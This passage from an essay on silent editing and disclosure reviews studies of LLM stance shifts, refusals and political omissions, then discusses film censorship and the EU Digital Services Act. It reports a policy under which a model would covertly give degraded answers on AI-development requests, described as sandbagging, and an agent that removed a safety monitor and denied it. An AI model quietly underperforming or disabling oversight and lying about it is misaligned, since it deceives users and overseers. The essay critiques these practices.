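GPT-5.6 Luna reversed fewer posts than Gemma on all four topics, but its reversals were still lopsided. It refused less than one per cent of the requests, so the refusal rate was again no guide to how much the model was changing.

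Some of the reversals are blatant. A small Llama model received a post that cheered on a woman and said "we all know" abortion is murder. It returned a post that praised the woman's courage and carried the hashtag #ProChoice. A Mistral model received a sarcastic post about ice cracking in summer, with the hashtag #climatechangehoax, and returned a sincere warning with the hashtag #ClimateAction, possibly because it missed the sarcasm.

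Few people would publish a post that contradicted them, so Tsirtsis and colleagues left the reversals out of their main analysis. The remaining posts, which stayed on the same side, still showed the slant. These smaller shifts probably matter more in practice, because a user skimming a polished version of their own post could easily miss one.

The scores may be inaccurate. The software learned from posts that people had already labelled, and it classified about 87 per cent of the tweets correctly, but only 82 per cent of those on feminism. It may also mistake tone for opinion. If posts against feminism tend to be ruder, a model that only removed the rudeness could seem to have a political slant towards feminism.

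In one example, someone joked about repeatedly being asked whether they were going to become a vicar, and the data set treats the post as an argument against atheism. The larger Gemma model made the joke chattier and added a request for prayers, which the software scored as a stronger stance against atheism. It's hard to see any argument about atheism in either version.

Tsirtsis and colleagues checked the scores by telling Gemma to adopt various ideological viewpoints before editing. As the viewpoint became more conservative, the edits' shift in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed. So the scoring software responds to opinion, though it may also respond to tone. The researchers suggest repeating the work with human participants, who could also say whether they would have accepted the edits.

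A model's stated opinions are a rather poor guide to how it edits, although auditors often test a model's politics by asking for them. Across models and topics, the correlation between the opinion a model stated and the direction of its edits was 0.41, where 1 is a perfect match. The models expressed favourable views of atheism when asked, but tended to edit posts in the opposite direction.

### How a small push could spread

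A change of two points in a hundred might not matter to one user. Tsirtsis and colleagues studied what would happen if the same language model edited posts across a whole social network. They adapted a standard model of how people influence one another, in which each person's opinion is a weighted mixture of the view they started with and the opinions they see in other people's posts. In the new version, people see those posts only after the AI has edited them.

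In an example with invented numbers, everyone starts at 0.5, exactly undecided. Each person gives a weight of 0.3 to their starting view and 0.7 to what they read. If a post expresses opinion *x*, the edited post expresses *y* = 0.9*x* + 0.07.

1. Everyone writes a post at 0.5. The edited posts read as 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.07 = 0.52, so one edit has moved the expressed opinion by 0.02.
2. People read the edited posts and update their opinions to 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.52 = 0.514.
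3. They write again, now at 0.514, and the edited posts read as about 0.533. People update to about 0.523.
4. The changes get smaller each time and stop when updating no longer changes anyone's opinion. That happens when *x* = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × (0.9*x* + 0.07), which gives *x* = 0.199 / 0.37, or about 0.538.

The average opinion has therefore moved by about 0.038, almost twice the effect of a single edit. The shift grows because each round of editing starts from opinions that earlier rounds have already moved. It stops growing because people keep giving some weight to their original view, and because the edits get weaker as opinion approaches 0.7, where this formula leaves a post unchanged.

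Amplification isn't inevitable. If *w* is the weight on a person's starting view and *m* is the 0.9 in the editing formula, the final shift equals the effect of one edit multiplied by

(1 − *w*) / (*w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *m*)).

With *w* = 0.3 this is about 1.9. If people were more stubborn, with *w* = 0.6, it would be about 0.6 and the final shift would be only 0.0125. The formula also assumes that everyone is equally stubborn and that influence is evenly balanced across the network.

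Tsirtsis and colleagues relaxed those assumptions in simulations that used a real network of about 81,000 Twitter accounts and the edits they had measured from Gemma. When 60 per cent of users let Gemma edit their posts, the average opinion on abortion shifted up to 8.9 times as much as it did from editing everyone's starting opinion once. Such a ratio can be large partly because the single edit had very little effect.

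The simulations used a real network but made-up opinions. The simulated users accepted every edit and took other people's edited posts at face value. Real users might reject some edits, or learn to discount posts that sound like a chatbot. For more than two years, LinkedIn offered a tool for improving posts, which it withdrew in 2026, but nobody has shown that the tool changed opinions there. The simulations make the danger plausible but don't establish how large it is.

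### One guideline in X's instructions to Grok

Researchers can rarely tell why a model leans one way, but they got an unusual opportunity to find out when the social network X published its instructions for "Explain this post", a feature in which the chatbot Grok adds context to a post. This is alteration by addition, since the post itself stays the same, but the added context may influence how other people read it.

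Tsirtsis and colleagues followed X's published instructions and had Grok explain 78 posts about abortion, half of them pro-choice and half pro-life. They ran each post five times, getting three statements per run, and used GPT-5.4 to classify the resulting 1,170 statements. Of Grok's statements about pro-choice posts, 35 per cent supported the post and 10 per cent opposed it. Most of its statements about pro-life posts were supportive, and 4 per cent were opposed.

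X's instructions contained four guidelines, and the researchers removed each in turn. One asked for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". ("Based" is internet slang for holding an opinion without caring who objects.) The slant was no longer statistically detectable when they removed that guideline, but it was still detectable when they removed any of the others.

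Changing one instruction and leaving the rest alone gives much better evidence of a cause than comparing different companies' models. It doesn't show what X intended, since the guideline doesn't mention abortion and whoever wrote it may not have thought about the subject. The test was also small and covered a single topic, using posts from 2016. But it shows how a general instruction about attitude can become a hidden value choice about a particular issue, possibly without anyone intending it.

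### Refusals and what they leave out

When somebody asks a model a question, there is no submitted text to compare with the answer. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) therefore asked models to copy text, putting the words "repeat after me" before each of 3,121 Wikipedia articles on 421 social and political topics. The correct answer is known in advance, so in principle anyone can spot a change without judging its meaning. They repeated the test every two weeks in the summer of 2025.

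In September, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 per cent of the articles and GPT-5 refused 1.2 per cent. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, refused 2.5 per cent in English and 2.7 per cent in Chinese. These figures include only explicit refusals, which Dai and colleagues identified from error messages and stock phrases such as "I can't repeat". They also describe, but do not count, replies in which the models summarised articles, offered redacted versions, stopped partway through or substituted other text. They found that sorting these replies took a great deal of reading by hand.

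In February 2025, DeepSeek refused to repeat the article on Taiwan in English, Chinese, Spanish and French. In April it answered with a different text, which called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". Counting only refusals would make this change look like an improvement.

GPT-5's low refusal rate is hard to interpret for the same reason. OpenAI had just moved from refusals to safe-completions, so GPT-5 may have copied more articles in full, or it may have replaced some refusals with summaries. In at least one case it disclosed the change. When it declined to repeat an article on ethnic stereotypes, it explained that the article contained derogatory material and gave a neutral summary instead.

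Repeating the audit revealed changes that OpenAI had not announced. Over two weeks in August, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 per cent. However, each topic has only about ten articles, so a few refusals can change the rate sharply. Two articles raised GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion from zero to 20 per cent.

When GPT-4.1's refusals on abortion also rose, Dai and colleagues reran some of the articles 100 times to check whether the rise was due to chance. GPT-4.1 openly refused to repeat the article "Abortion" 88 times and failed to comply in some less explicit way the other 12. It never refused to repeat an unrelated article, "Skilled worker". Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but reruns are expensive. A year of weekly audits would cost $11,000 to $14,000 in fees even without them.

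A model's explanation for a refusal is not much help in finding the cause. GPT-4.1 gave length as the reason for about 70 per cent of its refusals, including its refusal to repeat an article on the persecution of Uyghurs, yet it copied longer articles more than 380 times. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* describes models that refused to criticise the leaders of China or Saudi Arabia, citing a supposed policy against criticising named leaders, then wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles. The Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, tested ten models. On average they refused 34 per cent of requests for flyers and poems criticising governments that restrict speech, and 14 per cent for governments that don't. These are also refusal rates, so they don't measure how many of the flyers the models did write were tamer than the user wanted.

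### Omissions and false answers about politics

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, tried to measure omission as well as refusal. They analysed 156,486 replies from 14 models to the prompt "Tell me about [name]", covering 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. About 3.3 per cent of the replies were refusals.

To count omissions, the researchers used agreement among the models as the standard for what a reply should contain. If at least 80 per cent of the models linked a politician to a particular crime, for example, any model that didn't mention the crime was counted as omitting it. GPT-4o omitted at least one crime for 9 per cent of the 310 relevant figures from one group of developed countries. Wenxiaoyan, from the Chinese company Baidu, rarely refused questions about Chinese figures but had a high rate of omissions. Models tended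 either to refuse or to omit, so ranking them by refusals alone could make a model that often omits information look forthcoming.

The omission figures are much less reliable than the refusal figures. The models agreed on a crime for only nine of the 57 people born in China. Wenxiaoyan, Claude and YandexGPT had some of the highest omission rates, but they also gave shorter answers, which have to leave more out. Agreement among the models is also a questionable standard, because most of them were Western. And the method would not count a fact as omitted if nearly all of them left it out. Noels and colleagues call all of this "censorship" but acknowledge that they usually can't tell whether an omission was deliberate.

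Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, checked answers against known facts instead. They asked four Chinese models and five from elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36, Ernie Bot 32 and ChatGLM 10. None of the other models refused more than 3 per cent of the time. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter on average, even after they excluded refusals.

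About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the models from outside China. But two other Chinese models had rates of about 8 per cent, within the range of the foreign models. Asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model left out China's system for blocking foreign websites and praised the government for managing the internet according to law, an answer that resembles official language. Another described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. This might be an ordinary mistake, since language models sometimes invent biographies for people they have little information about.

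Pan and Xu considered two other explanations for the gap between Chinese and foreign models. If the Chinese models were simply less capable, they should also have done badly on less sensitive questions, but the gap was much smaller on 30 such questions. If the cause were Chinese-language training text, which decades of censorship have shaped, switching to English should have removed most of the gap. Models did refuse less in English, but the change was much smaller than the gap.

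That leaves government rules as a likely cause. Since August 2023, China has required AI services to uphold "core socialist values". ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was the only one released before the rules took effect. Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved the connection, because they could only compare existing models, which differ in many other ways.

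## Telling people that something was changed

Even after repeated testing, Pan and Xu could only infer why some models' answers had gaps. Whoever changes a text or an answer could tell people that they changed it, what they changed, and why. A viewer who knows that a network cut a programme can look for the full version, or at least hesitate before blaming the writers. If viewers also know what the network cut, they can judge whether it mattered. They need to know the reason to argue with the decision.

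### Monty Python and ABC

The comedy group Monty Python wrote its television series for the BBC under an agreement that let the BBC make only minor script changes without consulting the writers. Nothing in the agreement let the BBC alter a programme after recording. The BBC then sold American rights to Time-Life Films on terms that allowed cuts for commercials and censorship.

In July 1975 ABC arranged with Time-Life to show six half-hour Monty Python programmes as two ninety-minute specials. The group's representative asked the BBC how ABC could show them whole if commercials took up about 24 minutes of each special. The BBC replied that there was a "firm undertaking" not to segment them. On 3 October ABC broadcast the first special with 24 of its 90 minutes cut. Some cuts made room for commercials, and ABC said others removed offensive material.

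Monty Python did not see a tape until late November. On 15 December the group sued to stop the second special, which ABC planned to show on 26 December. Judge Lasker agreed that the editing had damaged the work, but he would not cancel a programme that ABC had already advertised. He ordered ABC to announce that the group dissociated itself from the special because of the editing.

In a press cutting on SOTCAA's *Monty Python* page, Terry Gilliam recalls that the group insisted on a "very straight announcement" over a blank screen. An ABC executive suggested turning it into a Python joke, and the group refused. An appeals panel then suspended Lasker's order and allowed ABC to say only that it had edited the programme, at the start of the special. Viewers did not learn what ABC had cut or that the writers objected.

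In *Gilliam v. American Broadcasting Companies*, the appeals court ordered a preliminary injunction that stopped ABC from showing the edited Monty Python programmes again before a full trial (Lumbard, 1976). The court thought Monty Python would probably win on copyright, because the group had kept the rights to its scripts and the BBC could not sell a right to edit that it did not have.

Lumbard also relied on the Lanham Act, a federal trademark law that prohibits false descriptions of a product's origin. The judges had watched both versions of the December special. In one sketch, a father starts listing words with sexual connotations and his wife empties a bucket of water over him. ABC's version left out the bucket, so the father suddenly appeared soaked. Lumbard concluded that ABC had presented "a mere caricature of their talents" as the group's own work.

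In Lumbard's view, ABC could have refused the programmes if it honestly thought them largely obscene, or it could have negotiated with the writers. It could not broadcast a substantially altered version without their permission.

Judge Gurfein agreed with the result but disagreed about notices. He thought the Lanham Act dealt only with mislabelling, so ABC would comply if it told viewers that Monty Python had not approved the editing. If the group felt that ABC had spoiled its work, it would have to rely on some other law, such as copyright or contract. Lumbard replied in a footnote that a few words probably couldn't erase the impression a broadcast makes, especially when viewers had no complete version to compare it with. Lumbard added that anyone who tuned in a few minutes late would miss an announcement at the start.

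Repeating the notice during the programme would help viewers who tuned in late, and Gurfein said he was not suggesting that it appear only at the beginning. Lumbard's point about comparison is harder to answer, because a viewer who knows that ABC edited the special still can't tell whether the cuts or the writing made a sketch unfunny. Gurfein was probably right that a notice would correct the label, and Lumbard was probably right that it would do much less for the group's reputation. Neither judge thought a notice could replace the writers' permission under copyright law.

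### Who needs to know

Authors have the best claim to all three disclosures, and they need them before publication, because their names go on the result and they may be able to suggest a better change, as Hitchcock did when he made Rebecca's death an accident. Monty Python learned about the October cuts more than seven weeks after the broadcast, when the group could only try to prevent the next cuts. Bradbury learned about the changes to *Fahrenheit 451* even later, from his readers.

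Final readers usually need less detail, but they need to be told that the text was changed, in a place where they will see it. A student taking the New York Regents exam had no time to study a list of edits to a Chekhov story. An ellipsis would have warned the student that the passage was incomplete, and a list kept elsewhere would have let a teacher check whether the cuts made a question unfair. When an edit settles a debatable question, final readers should also be told the reason, because they may otherwise mistake the editor's opinion for the author's.

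The user of an AI system is often an author too. Someone who asks a chatbot to polish a social media post will publish it under their own name, so they need to see what the chatbot changed. This matters most when an edit reverses the post's apparent stance, as some of the edits that Tsirtsis and colleagues measured did. If the user checks the edits and accepts them, the post expresses the user's view, and its readers have little reason to complain about the editing.

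A business that builds a product on someone else's model can keep its customers from learning that an answer was changed, much as a developer using DALL·E 3 could keep the rewritten prompts from its customers. Telling the business is not enough, because its customers are the ones who rely on the answer.

A person who asks for something dangerous can't expect a full account of what was left out, because that account might reveal the dangerous information. Naming the kinds of detail left out, as GPT-5 did in its reply about fireworks, is a reasonable compromise.

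### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. When the system detected certain requests about biology or cybersecurity, it visibly passed them to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic planned a different approach for requests about building the most advanced language models, including designing the systems and chips used to train them.

Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* quotes the plan from the original system card, Anthropic's 319-page description of the model's safeguards and tests. Anthropic would limit Claude's effectiveness on these requests, so the user would still get an answer but a worse one, and the limits would "not be visible to the user". According to the education company Data Science Dojo, Anthropic would do this by changing the prompt, fine-tuning the model, or using steering vectors, which adjust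 a model's internal calculations as it runs.

Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations, so the average is a poor guide to the effect on those organisations. If each of them sent an average amount of traffic, the limit would have affected about 30 per cent of their requests. The real figure may have been much lower, since organisations that build language models probably send more requests than most.

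Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reproduces the system card passage in which Anthropic explained the limit. Anthropic feared speeding up AI development as a whole, though it was unsure how serious that risk was. In particular, it did not want to help other developers build systems as dangerous as its own without comparable safeguards. Its terms already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and a technical limit would avoid helping the people most willing to break them.

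These reasons support limiting the help, but they would support an open refusal just as well. They also coincide with Anthropic's commercial interests, because the developers it did not want to speed up include its competitors.

Critics objected within a day. In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, the Substack writer mkotlikov complained of "premium rates for degraded output" and accused the model of silently sabotaging its own performance. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that AI researchers and developers were calling the policy "secret sabotage".

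Calling the limit "secret" was only partly fair. Anthropic had disclosed in the system card that Claude might hold back, but it did not tell users when Claude was doing so. A researcher who received poor code for training a model could not know whether the safeguard had weakened it, the problem was difficult, or Claude had made a mistake. Knowing about the policy could also make the researcher distrust unaltered answers. The limit met all three tests for silent alteration for anyone whose request it affected.

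Anthropic reversed the policy within about two days. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement to *WIRED*: "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting ..." On 11 June, Anthropic announced that it would visibly send these requests to Opus 4.8 too, starting that week (WinBuzzer, 2026). Willison welcomed the notice but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely.

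Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as revised on 11 June, describes different notices for different users:

- In the Claude apps, the system sends the request to the latest Opus model and tells the user which model handled it.
- Developers who connect their own software to Claude get a blocked request by default, with a category of reason. They can choose to have another model answer instead, and the response then records the switch.
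- In some other Claude interfaces, the switch happens automatically and the system records an event whenever it occurs.

A developer can therefore learn more about the reason than an app user who sees only the name of a model.

Anthropic also documented its changes to the system card. In a changelog, it stated that it had replaced its description of the original safeguard and listed the sections it revised. Readers can therefore see that the document changed and roughly what changed, but they need an earlier copy or a quotation such as Willison's to see the original wording.

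According to the changelog, Anthropic removed a footnote about the original safeguard from a section on the risk that a misaligned Claude model might undermine research at other AI developers. From outside, a model secretly following company policy could look much like a model undermining research on its own. Keeping the limit hidden would also have made it harder for researchers elsewhere to recognise the behaviour that Anthropic's own risk assessment warned about.

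### Does a rule for the model bind the safeguards around it?

Anthropic had already published a rule against this kind of answer in January, in *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). Under the rule, which Mowshowitz quotes, Claude should act as a "transparent conscientious objector" and make clear that it isn't helping, instead of "deceptively sandbagging".

Anthropic could argue that the rule did not apply to the Fable 5 safeguard, because the constitution describes how Claude should behave, but the safeguard was something Anthropic did to Claude. A model might try its hardest while a steering vector weakened its work, and it could not report a limit it didn't know about. Claude would then have obeyed the rule, but the user would still have received a deliberately weakened answer that looked like Claude's best.

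The constitution's preface makes that argument hard to defend. *Claude's Constitution; Anthropic, January 21, 2026* (2026) reprints the preface, which calls the document the "final authority" on Anthropic's vision for Claude's character and says the company aims to keep all its other guidance and training consistent with it. Fine-tuning is training, and instructions added to a prompt are a kind of guidance. Steering vectors are harder to classify, but the user's position is the same whichever method Anthropic uses, so it would be strange if the company could avoid its own rule by switching techniques.

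However, the preface only states an aim. The apology didn't settle the matter either, because Anthropic described a bad trade-off rather than a broken rule. Anthropic could remove the doubt by stating whether the openness it asks of Claude also applies to classifiers, steering and anything else it places around the model.

OpenAI has come closer to doing this. In the 2025 Model Spec, it promised people that it would be transparent about the important rules and reasons behind its models' behaviour, and would disclose more when it adapts that behaviour significantly. The promise covers the company's own conduct, so it does not depend on what information a model has. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also extends the Spec's public commitments to OpenAI's intentions in training and the limits it sets on deployment. But OpenAI might argue that it can keep its promise with a general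 announcement, like the one it made before ChatGPT began switching models in distressing conversations.

The October 2026 edition of the Model Spec lists honesty and transparency among its five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Being truthful about actions is a practical concern. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that the week before OpenAI published the new edition, it disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

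A model that deliberately gave a weak answer and called it complete would clearly break this principle. It is less clear whether truthfulness alone requires a model to volunteer that an answer is partial if it has made no claim either way. Other parts of the new edition favour openness. Mowshowitz reports that the model should make its actions legible and flag its disagreements with decisions, which would rule out expressing disagreement by quietly doing worse work. The model may also offer a safer alternative, and presenting it as an offer lets the user see that it differs from the request.

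OpenAI does want models to make one related kind of change without announcing it. Mowshowitz describes guidance that a model should use what it knows about a user silently or naturally where possible. This is sensible when the change reflects the user's own preferences, such as shorter answers for somebody who always asks for them. It becomes silent alteration if the model guesses wrongly about something the user cares about.

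### The case for silence

A notice can help the people a rule is meant to stop. Hollywood's writers could evade the Code because they knew what it prohibited, and an AI developer who sees a request go to Opus can reword it until the notice disappears. A developer who isn't told that an answer was weakened is left uncertain and might spend weeks on a poor design, which is an advantage for somebody who wants to slow dangerous projects.

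Anthropic's other safeguards weaken this argument for Fable 5. The company showed notices for biology and cybersecurity, where misuse could do more immediate harm than a rival AI developer could. Even with visible notices, it judged its cybersecurity safeguards extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. If notices were acceptable there, it is hard to see why chip design needed a hidden limit.

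Large AI companies can also test for hidden limits by giving the same task to another model and comparing the results. A student or a small research group is less likely to have the time or money to do this. Some of the people affected will also be innocent, because Anthropic prioritised broad detection to launch sooner. It promised to improve precision later. A person whose harmless request triggers a visible safeguard can reword it or complain, but if the safeguard is hidden, they may blame their own idea for the poor result.

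Companies can make probing difficult in other ways, such as the extra checks OpenAI applies to accounts that send many risky requests. Saying nothing about a change is still defensible in rare cases, such as when a user has half guessed how to make a chemical weapon and the notice itself would reveal information. But a general fear that misusers will adapt is not enough, because it would justify hiding almost any rule.

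People may also stop reading notices that appear all the time. Probably few of Puffin's readers noticed the statement on its copyright page. If a chatbot announced every small change of wording, its users would soon learn to ignore the announcements. But Anthropic expected to limit only three requests in 10,000. If those requests were spread evenly, someone who sent 20 a day would see a notice about once every five and a half months. People working on language models would see notices far more often, but they would also have the most use for them.

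When changes are constant, a company can limit notices to those the user would care about. An editing tool needn't report that it corrected a comma, but it should report removing a slur from a novelist's dialogue or reversing an argument. A user who has asked for a clean text with no commentary could still open a comparison with the original. Habits from training are harder to report, because it may be that neither the model nor the company can identify which answers they have affected. In that case, the best available notice is probably a general warning that the model tends to soften offensive language, although users would still have to check each text themselves.

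The reason for a change can be sensitive even when the change itself isn't. For example, a notice that gives the reason might reveal a teenager's age to somebody reading over their shoulder. This is an argument for withholding the reason, but a company can still disclose the change, as OpenAI could have done when ChatGPT switched models. Anthropic's constitution makes the same distinction by letting Claude withhold its reasons for holding back, but not the fact that it is doing so.

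Telling users that something was changed can also reveal why, if only one rule could have caused the change. Users learn less about the reason from a notice that covers several rules. For example, Anthropic's notice that Opus answered a request could result from a safeguard on cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, AI development or copying the model, though the user's question will often narrow the possibilities.

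A user who knows that an answer is incomplete, but not why, can look elsewhere but can't easily challenge the judgement behind the omission. A company can make that easier by publishing the general rule, even if it doesn't tell each user which part applied. Critics of Fable 5 could contest Anthropic's reasons for limiting AI research because Anthropic had published them in the system card, even though users wouldn't have been able to see when the limit was applied.

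## Alternatives to silent editing: labels, choice and appeal

A notice tells people about an edit but leaves the edit in place. In 1968 Hollywood tried to avoid most edits by replacing the Production Code with age ratings, so that film-makers could keep difficult material and cinemas could turn children away. Other systems let the audience choose the cuts, or let a gatekeeper restrict material only if it gives reasons people can contest. Each of these approaches has a rough counterpart in today's AI products.

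### Why Hollywood switched to ratings

The Code had depended on the studios' wish to satisfy official censors and on their control of cinemas. Both weakened after the war. In 1948 the Supreme Court ruled against the major companies in an antitrust case, and over the next decade they gave up their cinemas. Independent cinema owners had less reason to turn away a profitable film because it lacked a seal. The Court also extended free-speech protection to films in 1952 and further limited the censor boards in the 1960s. As The Science Survey's *Suitable for General Audiences* (2021) points out, this reduced the need for self-censorship. Studios gained less by cutting a film in advance when the boards had less power to cut it afterwards.

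Meanwhile, producers were testing the Code. United Artists temporarily left the trade association in 1953 to release *The Moon Is Blue* without a seal and avoid a fine. According to *Censorship and Self-Regulation*, three state boards banned the film and four approved it. By 1959, Jack Hamilton of *Look* magazine thought that many producers evaded the Code while claiming to uphold it, and that it survived only as a buffer against more troublesome censorship.

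Britain and France already rated films by age, but American cinema owners objected that age ratings were censorship. *Variety* thought they were really worried about revenue, since teenagers were more likely than their parents to go to a film. The Motion Picture Association of America studied the idea in 1959 but did nothing for several years. Jack Valenti, who became its president in 1966, introduced ratings on 1 November 1968, together with the cinema owners' association. EBSCO's *Motion Picture Association of America Rating System* lists the original categories as G for general audiences, M for mature audiences, R for restricted, and X, which admitted nobody under 16.

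### Cutting a film to get a milder rating

The Motion Picture Association's *A Brief History of Rating Movies for 50 Years* credits the ratings with supporting artistic freedom. A producer who accepted an X could keep every scene, but doing so was expensive. Billheimer's *The Rise of the Rating System* cites estimates that an R reduced attendance by 20 per cent and an X by 50 per cent. If both figures start from the same baseline, a film that would otherwise have sold a million tickets would sell 500,000 with an X and 800,000 with an R, so cutting it just enough to move from X to R would increase its audience by 60 per cent.

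So producers and directors asked the rating board what they needed to cut. The men who ran the board were well prepared for these conversations because they had previously enforced the Code.

Hollywood should have expected this, since it already had experience with ratings. From 1936 the Catholic Legion of Decency had published a list that graded films from A-I, acceptable for everybody, to C, condemned. Studios sent most of their films to the Legion's office for preview, and many came back for recutting. In 1956 the Legion objected to MGM's *Tea and Sympathy*, although the PCA had passed it. In a letter in the film, an older woman tells a former student that their sexual encounter was wrong, and the Legion wanted her to condemn it more strongly. MGM called Deborah Kerr back to record a new version. The priest who had asked for the change was still unhappy, but the Legion didn't condemn the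 film.

Later technology made such changes harder to see. In 1999 Warner Bros. hid parts of an orgy scene in Stanley Kubrick's *Eyes Wide Shut* behind computer-generated figures so that the American release could get an R rating. The rating indicated who could buy a ticket, but not that the studio had altered the film to get it.

A label probably leads producers to edit their work whenever it would lose them enough customers. Ratings still gave film-makers more freedom than the Code did, because they could refuse the cuts and release the film through the ordinary system. Many producers, though, couldn't afford to release a film with an X.

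### Labels on AI output

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark generated text, pictures, sound and video so that software can detect them as AI-generated or manipulated, as Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content* explains. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, with an extension, now ended, to 2 December for generative systems already on the market. Organisations that publish deepfakes, or AI-generated text on matters of public interest, must also disclose that the content is AI-generated or manipulated. Text is exempt from this disclosure if a person has substantively reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility for it.

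These labels show that AI was involved, but not whether a rule changed the result, so a faithful answer and a softened one would get the same label.

The marking duty also exempts tools that help with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input. The European Commission gives spelling and grammar correction as examples. The exemption is sensible for minor corrections, but a grammar edit can also change meaning, as when Claude Haiku changed a student's reasoning about self-driving cars. That edit probably falls outside the exemption, but a mark still wouldn't have shown the student which sentence to check.

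A copy of the rewritten prompt, like the one Microsoft gave developers using DALL·E 3, is much more informative. But the developers' customers might never see it, and it couldn't show preferences the image model had learned in training. Users who see Anthropic's notice that another model has answered in place of Claude Fable 5 know that they got a substitute, but not what Fable 5 would have written.

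Labels could also create the same incentive in AI that ratings created in film. If a chatbot had to label every answer it had limited, and users disliked the labels, its maker might train it to avoid whatever triggered them. Ideally, this would lead to fewer unnecessary limits, but it might instead lead to vaguer answers that didn't require a label.

### CleanFlicks and the household filter

CleanFlicks and similar companies sold and rented edited copies of Hollywood films to people who wanted milder versions. The studios and a group of directors fought these companies in court for years, and on 6 July 2006 Richard Matsch, a federal judge in Denver, ruled against four of the companies. They had five days to stop selling and renting the copies, according to the Directors Guild of America's *US Federal Court Rules in Favor of Copyright Protection* (2006).

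CleanFlicks argued that its business let people with different moral standards watch films, and that customers could compare the original and edited versions to decide whether a film had needed the sex, violence and bad language. Princeton CITP's *CleanFlicks Ruled an Infringer* (2006) describes how Matsch rejected this. Congress had considered the subject while the case was pending, and had legalised filtering that did not create a new DVD, but not the sale of edited copies.

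That law, the Family Movie Act of 2005, lets a member of a private household edit a film for home viewing if nobody makes a fixed copy of the altered version, as Deeth Williams Wall's *Commercial Censorship Meets Copyright* explains. The ruling therefore did not affect ClearPlay, a company whose software skips material viewers find objectionable.

Both companies' customers knew about the cuts and wanted them, so neither company altered films silently. Matsch was protecting the film-makers, for whom "the right to control the content of the copyrighted work" was the essence of copyright. But the difference between a filter and an edited disc also matters to viewers, because a family can switch off a filter and watch the whole film. An edited disc contains only one version, and somebody who borrows it may not know about the cuts.

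When viewers choose the edit themselves, an outside rule no longer imposes it, and they know a scene is missing and can look for it if they become curious. Their choice also doesn't affect what their neighbours see. Puffin's decision to sell both versions of Roald Dahl's books had a similar advantage, at least for people buying paper copies.

However, a parent may choose the filter and a child may watch the result without knowing it was filtered, which is roughly what happened when the Bowdlers' father read them Shakespeare. The filter's maker also has to decide what counts as objectionable. A viewer of *Black Fury* who asked to skip violence could lose the scene in which a company guard kills a miner, and with it much of the film's case against private police, which the viewer did not ask to skip.

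### Content settings in chatbots

ChatGPT's age checks and parental controls resemble a household filter, but they offer a choice only between versions that OpenAI designed. A parent can't inspect a list of softened answers and restore the ones that seem harmless.

A more basic problem is that a chatbot trained to prefer milder language may have no uncut version to restore, whereas ClearPlay's software skips scenes in a film that already exists.

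Users can also state their preferences in the request, for instance by asking an editing tool to keep all the swearing. This is flexible and free, but unreliable. The models that Abdulhai and colleagues tested rewrote too much even when told to make minimal edits, so a novelist would have to compare the edited text with the original to check whether the instruction had worked.

Choice also can't replace every rule. A family that filters a film bears nearly all the consequences, but a user who turned off a chatbot's limits on chemical weapons could endanger other people. User settings make the most sense for matters such as profanity, sexual content in fiction and bluntness, where the company is mainly guessing at what users want.

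### The EU's duty to give reasons

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law of 2022 on online services, takes a different approach. A company may still restrict what people post, but it must explain itself. The text published by the Council of the EU applies this duty to hosting services, which store information that their users provide. If a hosting service restricts a user's material because it is illegal or breaks the service's terms, Article 17 requires a "clear and specific statement of reasons". The statement must include:

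- what the service restricted and, where relevant, for how long;
- the facts behind the decision, including any use of automated tools;
- the law or contract term involved, and why the material breaks it;
- how the user can contest the decision.

Online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread users' material to the public, have to provide an appeal as well. Users have at least six months to complain, free of charge, and software alone can't decide the complaint. They can then go to an independent dispute body, which normally decides within 90 days. Its decision doesn't bind the platform, but the platform must pay the fees if it loses.

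Article 17 of the Digital Services Act covers some alterations as well as removals. Husovec (2024), in *Principles of the Digital Services Act*, says platforms must explain redacting content but usually needn't explain attaching a warning to it. If somebody posted an Isaac Bashevis Singer story and a platform removed the word "Jewish", as New York's examiners did, the platform would have to give that person its reasons, but it might not have to give them to the story's readers. Husovec thinks the wording could cover readers, but that the drafters probably had in mind the people who post material and those who report it.

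The Production Code Administration gave film producers its objections in writing and let them appeal. The EU's Digital Services Act gives similar protections to ordinary users, who have far less bargaining power than a studio like MGM had.

### Whether it covers an AI assistant

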